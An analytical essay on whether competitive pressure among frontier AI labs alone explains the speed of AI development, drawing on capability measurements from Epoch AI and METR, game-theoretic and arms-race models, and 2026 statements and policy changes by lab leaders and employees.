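# Whether competition alone explains the speed of frontier AI development

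## The claim and what it has to explain

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the main ones in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Each of these companies, or labs, releases a new model every few months. Many of the people who build the models worry that capability is rising faster than anyone can make it safe, and say that no company can do much about this alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

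Behind such statements lies a claim about causes: frontier AI develops as fast as it does because each lab fears that its rivals will leave it behind if it slows. The usual name for this pattern is a race dynamic, in which each lab goes fast because the others do, or because it fears they will. The claim could answer any of four questions:

- why labs feel pressure at all
- why the pace is as high as it is
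- why the pace has risen
- why no lab slows down alone

People often use evidence on one of these questions to answer the others. The employees' statement is evidence about why labs feel pressure and why none slows down alone. It does not explain why the pace is as fast as it is, because a lab with slow rivals could keep up by moving slowly. Constant pressure also cannot explain why the pace has increased. If rivalry is behind the increase, something about the rivalry must have changed, such as the number of close competitors or how much a lab gains by being ahead (in customers, profit, talent or influence).

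### Three strengths of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that rivalry, together with each lab's wish not to fall far behind, is enough to answer all four questions. The labs need no particular desire for profit, no government urging them on and no great belief in the technology.

In the middle form of the claim, something else started the race, perhaps commercial hope or scientific ambition, but the race has since become self-sustaining. It would continue at its present speed even if every cause except the rivals' own speed disappeared. The same thing can happen at a football ground. A few people in front stand up to see a goal, the rows behind stand up to see over them, and ten minutes later everyone is still standing although nothing is happening on the pitch.

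On the weak form of the claim, rivalry strengthens a drive that comes from elsewhere and produces nothing without one. Similarly, the crowd at an exciting match stands because of the match, and the heads in front only make people stretch further.

Much writing on AI risk claims that competition amplifies risk, which is different from claiming that it speeds up development. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, lists race dynamics among the factors that amplify risk, because labs under pressure to answer a competitor's breakthrough with their own releases often cut safety evaluations short. This could be true even if competition adds little to the speed at which capabilities grow. A lab that skips a month of testing raises the risk and launches sooner, but its research may be going no faster than before.

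### Removing a cause to see what happens

The natural way to test whether rivals, the prize, or the state's interest in AI is a cause of the speed is to ask whether development would slow without it. This counterfactual test works well when a single cause is responsible, but it misleads when there are two causes and each is sufficient on its own.

Suppose that a lab moves at speed 10 today and would move at speed 2 if it had no rivals and no prize to win. The numbers here are illustrative.

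| How the causes combine | Speed today | Without rivals | Without the prize | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry alone suffices | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Rivalry amplifies the prize | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Rivalry and the prize each suffice | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

If rivals and the prize are each enough to produce the full speed, removing only one of them changes nothing. Neither is a cause by that test, even though together they account for the whole difference between 2 and 10. To avoid this problem, we can remove causes in combination as well as one at a time, and ask whether a factor is a necessary part of some set of factors that together would be enough.

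In the amplifier case, removing the rivals lowers speed by 4 points and removing the prize lowers it by 8. Those losses add up to 12 points, but only 8 could be lost. So when causes multiply one another, a statement such as "competition accounts for half the pace" has no clear meaning.

It is also hard to remove one factor at a time. Removing a lab's rivals would end the competitive pressure, but it might enlarge the prize, because the lab would have the whole market to itself. The test's result depends on when the factor is removed. On the middle form of the claim, removing the original cause in 2022 would have prevented the race, but removing it in 2026 would have no effect.

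### Two speeds, and how fast they are

"Pace" covers two quantities. Development speed is how fast a lab's best internal capability grows, and release speed is how soon the lab puts models on the market. Either can outpace the other. In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google was releasing models faster with Gemini 4 Neon, which was only slightly more intelligent than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), but the capability already existed inside the company.

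The difference between release speed and development speed matters for the claim because labs mostly see one another's releases. A rival's launch directly pressures a lab to release sooner, but it speeds up development only if the lab responds by training better models sooner, which takes more than moving up a launch date.

One of two widely used measures of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. According to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. The unit is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores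 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI warns that a slope means nothing by itself, though a change in slope shows faster or slower progress.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the frontier improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. Epoch AI noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This is awkward for the strong form of the claim, because a new technique would raise the pace whether or not the labs were racing. A defender has to argue that competition produced the technique, or spread it much sooner than it would otherwise have spread.

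The other measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. To find it, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are. The model itself usually needs much less time than the person did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every four months.

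The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about one every four months.

Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its task suite has too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) had already found that results were growing more sensitive to the analyst's choices, and fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The latest edition, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked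 them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend looks more reliable than any single horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times, by contrast, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

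Naam (2026) raises a sharper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the chart would predict. Rapid progress is therefore well supported only for tasks whose results a computer can check.

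Both measures also rest mainly on public models, so they track development speed at a delay. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, which covered three internal models better than any public one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports METR's central finding that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that the rate had hardly changed apart from a single jump. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. If that share is roughly right, the direct cause of much of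 Anthropic's recent speed-up was its own use of AI, not a change in what its rivals were doing, though competition may still explain why it started using AI this way so quickly.

### Why no lab slows alone: two games

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If "everyone goes fast" is an equilibrium, no lab can gain by slowing down alone, even if every lab would prefer that all of them go slowly.

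Two different games have this property. In the tables, each cell gives lab A's payoff and then lab B's, and higher is better.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Assurance game:

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, going fast is best whatever the rival does. Lab A gets 4 instead of 3 against a slow rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both labs go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by going slow. In the assurance game, going fast is best only if the rival does too. Against a slow rival, lab A gets 4 by going slow and 3 by going fast. Both labs going slow is an equilibrium, and so is both going fast. The labs can get stuck in the worse one, going fast, simply because each expects the other to go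 fast, just as spectators can stay standing because each expects the others to.

Trust in the rival can make slowing the better choice in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose lab A assigns probability *p* to lab B going slow. In the assurance game, slowing yields 1 + 3*p* on average and going fast yields 2 + *p*, so slowing is better once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing yields 1 + 2*p* and going fast yields 2 + 2*p*, so going fast is better by one point at every value of *p*.

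The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits the idea of a self-sustaining race less well than its popularity suggests. In that game, a lab would go fast even against a slow rival, because the prize for getting ahead raises its payoff from 3 to 4. In the assurance game, a lab goes fast because its rival does. Everyone going fast is an equilibrium of both games, so the fact that no lab slows down alone doesn't show which game the labs are in.

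Writers on AI races mostly use the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a payoff matrix of this kind, then argues that the matrix overrates the benefits of racing and ignores the chance that racing makes opponents race. In the laboratory game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development beats safe development in every round, but each unsafe choice adds to a private risk that can wipe out the company's whole payoff at the end of the race, which lasts nine rounds on average. If that risk is high enough, unsafe development can be the worse choice over the whole race. People may not weigh the risk this way. In the experiment of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the size of the risk mattered less than the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling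 behind.

Repetition blurs the line between the games further. Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each stays slow until the other goes fast, after which it goes fast for good. A lab that breaks the pattern gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a lab that stays slow gets 3 every round. Staying slow is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half. The repeated game then has a slow equilibrium as well as a fast one, provided that each lab can see what the other is doing. That condition is hard to meet because development speed is hidden inside the companies.

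The labs' own position on whether competition alone explains their speed is ambiguous. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But if a lab would slow once it had that assurance, the situation it describes is an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. Martin also mentions that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and that markets react badly to talk of a slowdown, which is a pressure unrelated to trust.

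What would slow development depends on which explanation is right. If the labs are in an assurance game, reassurance could be enough, such as inspections that let each lab verify the other's development speed. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, reassurance would give each lab a better opportunity to pull ahead. Slowing development would then take a limit that binds every lab at once, or a prize so much smaller that a lab would gain less by pulling ahead than by mutual restraint. If governments are pushing the labs forward for national security reasons, state policy would have to change, and an agreement among companies would last only as long as their governments tolerated it. If rivalry and the prize are each sufficient to explain the speed, a pact that ended the rivalry but left the prize intact would not slow development.

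## The case that the race keeps itself going

The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is by someone who teaches philosophy students about the risk from superintelligent AI. Many of the students, once they understand the argument, ask why anyone is still building such AI. The usual answer is that AI development is an arms race, so if one developer stops, another will build it anyway. The essay disputes this, but many people at the labs believe it and have a more detailed version.

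Suppose the leaders of a lab come to believe that their next models could cause a catastrophe, and they consider stopping. If they stop, their rivals will carry on, because they have their own chips, researchers and investors. Customers and some of the lab's staff will move to those rivals, and advanced AI will arrive at the same time or slightly later.

Stopping does not make a lab safe either, because if a rival loses control of its AI, the harm reaches both labs.

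The lab has also lost its say over what happens next. While it was at the frontier, it could study the newest models and advise governments on rules for them. Now less careful companies do both. Even a short delay can put a lab at a disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

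So the lab carries on. Its rivals reason the same way, so they carry on too, as the lab expected. This can happen even if nobody wants the technology for its own sake.

The strength of the argument depends on its assumptions about how rivals respond, how much danger one more lab adds, and what a lab loses by being behind. Economists and philosophers have built models that make these assumptions explicit.

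### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) turns a version of this reasoning into a formal model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

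A team's payoff depends on who wins and whether the AI works:

- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − *e* if another team's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*, because with probability *s* the AI works and the team gets 1 rather than 1 − *e*. The gain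 from the cut is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The cost is that in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now likelier by *ε*, which costs *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With a ceiling of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take full precautions. Three teams choose a safety level of two-thirds, which means a one-in-three chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60%, but it is 20% if their enmity falls to 0.5.

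If enmity is zero, the gain from cutting safety is zero too, however many teams there are and whatever the ceiling on capability. Cutting safety would only add danger, so the reason to hurry disappears. (When each team knows its own capability but not the others', the formula in the paper leaves some risk even at zero enmity. But full precautions by everyone would then give every team the maximum payoff of 1, so that is an equilibrium as well.)

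Enmity and the number of teams enter the model's formula for *s* only as a product, so extra rivals make a bad situation worse if there is some enmity and have no effect if there is none.

Formally, enmity is the gap between the value of winning and the value of seeing someone else win, whatever its cause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if the advantage of moving first is not especially strong. On this reading, enmity is mostly a desire for the prize, as when a lab minds losing because the winner takes the customers.

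Distrust could also open the gap. A lab may fear what a rival would do with a working AI, or may believe that the world is better off with itself in front. Distrust needs no profit motive and concerns rivals, so it fits the claim that competition alone is enough. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies and merging into joint projects, which address distrust as much as money. Distrust of a rival's carelessness doesn't count, though, because the safety level already covers it.

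The model also shows why close rivals are dangerous. Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its average payoff is then about *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With an enmity *e* of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Surprisingly, the teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

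The model does not explain development speed. In it, chance sets each team's capability, and a team can get ahead only by taking less care. The model also assumes that every team races and cannot stay out. It is good evidence that rivalry can make labs skip precautions, but this is more relevant to release speed.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. The first firm to reach AGI gains a great deal, but doom hurts every firm.

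In the model, when more firms join the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous, even if the industry as a whole has no new money or technology. Rivalry alone can therefore speed up development. But giving each firm more resources also always brings AGI forward, however many firms there are. The number of serious labs and their budgets have both grown since 2022, so the model alone can't show which mattered more.

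The most striking result is that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In an article from the authors' school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains why: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

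A small example shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that two labs are racing, which creates a 30% risk of a disaster that would cost every lab 10. If a third lab joins, the risk rises to 35%, and the third lab has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3 if there is no disaster. If it stays out, it can expect −3. If it joins, it can expect

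0.35 × (−10) + 0.65 × ⅓ × 3 = −3.5 + 0.65 = −2.85.

Both outcomes are bad, but joining is better. If the prize were only 0.5, joining would give −3.39, and the lab should stay out.

To extend the example back to the start of the race, suppose a lab racing alone would create a 25% risk and be certain to win the prize if nothing went wrong, and two labs racing would have equal chances of winning it.

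| Rivals already racing | Risk if the lab stays out | Risk if it joins | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining, prize 3 | Payoff from joining, prize 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25% | 0 | −0.25 | −2.13 |
| One | 25% | 30% | −2.50 | −1.95 | −2.83 |
| Two | 30% | 35% | −3.00 | −2.85 | −3.39 |

With a prize of 3, no lab would start the race, because racing alone is worth less than doing nothing. But if one lab starts by mistake, perhaps because it underestimates the danger, the others should join, and then no lab gains by leaving, including the one that made the mistake. The race can therefore continue after its original cause is gone. If the prize falls to 0.5, however, every lab does better by leaving, whatever the others do, and the race ends.

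The example also relies on the third lab adding little danger. The lab gains from joining only if it adds less than about 6.4 percentage points of risk, and here it adds 5. The trouble comes from a hazard externality, meaning each lab bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its own speed adds. Each lab would lose 10 in a catastrophe, so the 5 points of added risk make the third lab and each of its two rivals lose 0.5 in expectation, and the rest of the world may lose far more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this externality from the contest for the prize and estimates the size of each.

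Models of this kind differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make anyone stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. A larger catastrophe doesn't deter them, and a greater risk makes the region larger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries instead of companies and finds that pausing becomes a country's best response if it regards catastrophe as worse than losing to its rival and the risk is high enough.

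This disagreement matters for the third lab's choice. If its joining left the risk at exactly 30%, the expected harm from a disaster would be the same whether or not it joined, and so wouldn't affect the choice. But joining adds 5 percentage points, so the size of the harm matters. If the disaster's harm were 20 instead of 10, staying out would give −6 and joining −6.35, so the lab should stay out. A lab's leaders can't claim both that their company makes a real difference to how AI turns out and that its racing adds no significant danger, unless they think that difference is for the better.

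Many labs do think that their joining the race would make it safer. If the third lab is careful enough that joining lowers the risk from 30% to 28%, joining gives −2.8 even with no prize, compared with −3 for staying out. This is the strongest version of the argument about having a say. It makes racing rational even for a lab that has no interest in money. Its weakness is that any lab can believe it. If all three labs think they are the careful one, all three race, and at least some of them are wrong.

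The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggests that a lab's restraint can affect its rivals. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off.

### A race that needs only suspicion

The models above require something worth winning, or at least a lab that thinks it is safer than the rest. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) comes closer to a race with almost no outside cause. Two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. A player almost always has the preferences of the assurance game, meaning it wants to arm only if it expects the other to. But there is a small chance that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does.

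Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which an arms race is certain. In an earlier version of the paper, Baliga and Sjöström (2001) attribute this to a "multiplier effect", which even an arbitrarily small chance can set off.

Another example with invented numbers shows how such a small chance can spread. Each lab would rather race once the probability that its rival will race reaches a certain level, its tipping point. One lab in a hundred races whatever happens. The rest have tipping points spread evenly between 0% and 90%, and no lab knows its rival's.

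Every lab knows there is at least a 1% chance of facing a rival that always races. This makes labs with tipping points up to 1% race as well, which raises the chance of facing a racing rival to 2.1%. Labs with tipping points up to 2.1% should then race, and the chance rises to 3.3%. After about 25 steps, every lab is racing, including labs that would have stayed slow at an 85% chance of facing a racing rival. Each lab can work through these steps in its head, without waiting for them to happen, and conclude that it should start racing now.

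The chain reaction turns a small suspicion into a certain race only if, at every level of suspicion, a slight increase would tip enough more labs into racing. If all the ordinary labs have tipping points above 50%, the 1% that always race don't frighten the others. The others can then stay slow, although they would still race if they all expected a race.

Talk can undo the spread, even "cheap talk", which has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. Baliga and Sjöström show that if the type of player that always arms is rare enough, there is an equilibrium with talk in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. A lab that always races has good reason to sound friendly, but talk can work without exposing that lab, as long as it breaks the chain of labs racing because they fear others will.

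Suppose that the labs with tipping points below 5%, about one in 18, say they are nervous, and all the others send a friendly message. About 1.1% of the friendly labs always race. Every other friendly lab has a tipping point of at least 5%, so a 1.1% risk isn't enough to make it race, and two friendly labs can stay slow. But it is hard to give the nervous labs a reason to be honest, and if everyone ignores the messages, the race is still an equilibrium.

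Fudenberg and Koh (2026) similarly find in *Racing to Ruin* that when two AI firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.

This model is the best theoretical support for the strong form of the claim. It has no large prize, and almost no player wants an arms race. The remaining reason to race is the disadvantage of staying slow while the other side goes fast, and the strong form already includes a wish not to fall far behind. If falling behind did no harm, no lab would have a reason to race out of fear. The model also offers only a choice between arming and not arming, so it can explain why everyone races but not how fast.

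### What the labs say

Lab leaders have already exchanged nonbinding statements about pausing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed and said that it would be better for the world. In a pure assurance game with trusting players, those two statements might have been enough to bring about a pause. But Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If he thinks a pause needs enforcement, he must think that a rival could break a promise to slow down.

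A month later, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

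This is the closest thing on record to a lab publishing a reaction rule, a statement of how fast it goes given what its rivals do. It is better evidence than an interview because the company changed a policy that its critics would hold it to. It supports the argument about lost influence almost word for word, since it treats pausing as acceptable for a lab that is well ahead and unacceptable for one that would fall behind. But the rule applies only when a pause is due, and doesn't cover how fast Anthropic would develop its models with a comfortable lead or no rivals.

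*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of competing labs, calls for the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. It does not call for any company to slow down. Signatories made the argument more bluntly in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which no one is willing to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, wrote that such measures will work only internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

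John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reasoning resembles Baliga and Sjöström's. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A lab that wants to slow down gains little if its rivals can't tell. Schulman also wanted the labs to begin designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

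Amodei made his own proposal in September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI (2026), it set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to letting in evaluators, but not to slowing down, as one would expect from a company that believes slowing down works only if others do it too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. This is a small example of one lab responding to another, though letting in evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

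The testimony is consistent and comes from people at competing companies. It is good evidence that the labs sincerely believe one lab slowing down on its own would be useless, though they could be wrong.

### A convenient thing to believe

Blaming rivals also suits the labs, because it presents their decision to build a dangerous and profitable technology as a response to somebody else's. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability", on the reasoning that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. It adds that this apparent inevitability gives governments an excuse not to act, as though the race had its own momentum, even though the U.S. government has been pushing American AI companies forward.

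Defenders of the labs can answer that a convenient belief may still be true. In the illustration above, every lab would prefer that nobody raced, yet each races without deceiving itself or anyone else. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also explains behaviour that looks hypocritical from outside, such as asking for regulation while investing billions in development. According to UChicago Harris, a firm may support rules for the whole industry because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm can therefore want a speed limit that binds every lab out of self-interest, without any special public spirit.

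This reply explains why a trapped lab would ask for common rules, but a lab that isn't trapped might ask for them too. A lab gives up little by asking while no such rule exists, and rules can keep out new competitors, which would suit an established lab racing for profit. A proposal is better evidence of a lab's motives when it would require a larger sacrifice from that lab. Requesting tools that could one day slow the industry is therefore weaker evidence than supporting a specific limit on the signatories' own next model would be.

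The models also create a problem for the labs that rely on them. If a credible commitment by one firm leads its rivals to slow down, a lab that sincerely wants a slower race should look for ways to make such a commitment. The labs' best answer is that nobody would believe them, because outsiders can't see development speed and a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. This is a reasonable defence of a lab that doesn't slow down alone, but a weaker one of a lab that hasn't yet tried to make its speed visible to others.

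## Why the wish to keep up does not set a speed by itself

The arguments for a self-sustaining race explain why a lab would match its rivals' speed, but not what that speed would be. If each lab wants only to stay close to the others, they would all be satisfied with any shared speed, including a slow one.

### Three labs and a pacesetter

Suppose that labs A, B and C start with equally good models. Each has a speed it would choose if it had no rivals. Each will tolerate being six months behind, meaning that it has today what the leader had six months ago, and will speed up only as much as it must to avoid falling further behind.

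If all three would choose speed 1 on their own, they all go at speed 1. Nobody falls behind, so the fear of falling behind changes nothing, however strong it is.

Now suppose that lab C prefers speed 3, perhaps because its investors want quick returns. A and B continue at speed 1 for nine months, until they are six months behind. They then go at speed 3 too, staying six months behind C. A's leaders could truthfully say that they had to move this fast to keep up. But C sets the speed, and it would go at speed 3 with or without rivals.

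C's best model is the frontier. If A and B stopped caring about their position, they would drop back to speed 1, but the frontier would still advance at speed 3. In this example, rivalry triples the speed of A and B without speeding up the frontier. A pact between A and B to slow down would not slow the frontier either, but if C slowed to speed 1, A and B would do the same six months later.

Having more companies makes a pacesetter more likely. If each has a 10% chance of preferring speed 3, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three companies and 65% with ten. This effect comes from the number of companies, not from any company's fear of the others.

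Wanting to lead is different from wanting to keep up. If A and B each want to be three months ahead of the other, no pair of speeds satisfies both, so each keeps accelerating until something else stops it. Rivals often want both to keep up and to lead. The National Security Archive (2021), introducing mid-Cold War documents, notes that neither superpower wanted an "inferior" position and that both sought an advantage. But a lab that wants to lead needs some reason to value the lead, and the strong form of the claim is supposed to explain the speed of development without one.

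### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model has one equation for each side. If *x* is one side's level of arms and *y* the other's, then

change in *x* = reaction × *y* − burden × *x* + own motive,

and the equation for *y* has the same form. The reaction term makes a side arm faster when its rival has more arms. The burden term slows it as its own arms become expensive and tiring to maintain. The last term, which Richardson called grievance, is constant and covers the side's reasons for arming that do not depend on the rival's level.

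For AI labs, *x* and *y* could stand for yearly spending on development, as a rough proxy for development speed. Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson never specified what the levels measure. This lets people apply the model to almost any rivalry, and makes it hard to prove wrong.

If two identical labs each have a burden of 0.5, a reaction of 0.4 and an own motive of 1, the change when both are at level *x* is 0.4*x* − 0.5*x* + 1, which is zero at *x* = 10. Below 10 both labs speed up, and above 10 the burden outweighs the other two terms and they slow down. Without a rival the reaction term disappears, and a lab settles at 2. If the own motive is 0, a lab falls to 0 with or without a rival.

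| Reaction (burden 0.5) | Own motive 0 | Own motive 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rival) | Falls to 0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.4 | Falls to 0 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.5 | Stays wherever it starts | Rises by 1 each period, without end |
| 0.6 | Grows about 10% each period from any start above 0 | Grows without limit |

With a reaction of 0.4, competition strongly amplifies the labs' own motives. Removing the rival cuts the level by 80%, and at a reaction of 0.49 the labs would settle at 100, fifty times the level of a lab on its own. But labs with no motive of their own end at 0 in both cases. Evidence that rivalry accounts for most of the speed therefore does not show that rivalry alone is enough to produce it.

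The strong form of the claim depends on the case with a reaction of 0.6, in which any small start grows without limit. The ratio of reaction to burden is the amount by which a lab raises its target speed for each extra unit of its rival's speed. This is 0.8 units at a reaction of 0.4 and 1.2 units at 0.6. In a self-sustaining race, then, a lab has to answer every increase with a larger one, which is more than keeping up. At a reaction of 0.5, labs match each other exactly, and if they have no other motive for speed, a common speed stays wherever it starts.

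Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the two levels instead of the rival's level itself. It is the closest of his models to a wish to keep up, and its levels never grow without limit. Two identical labs have no gap between them, so each settles at 2, the level it would reach alone. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reports that Richardson rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur, although he had no doubt that rivalry has some effect. Anthropic's revised policy partly resembles this version, since a lab that responds to the gap slows down when it is ahead, and under the policy Anthropic might still pause if it had a significant lead.

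In the runaway case, the race can continue after its cause is gone, as the middle form of the claim requires. If the reaction stays at 0.6 but each lab's own motive changes from 1 to −1, both labs would rather do less. The change is then 0.1*x* − 1, so levels above 10 keep growing and levels below 10 shrink. Two labs that start from 0 with a motive of 1 reach level 10 after about seven periods. The race therefore dies away if their motive reverses after six periods, but continues if it reverses after eight, even though neither lab wants it to. Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness".

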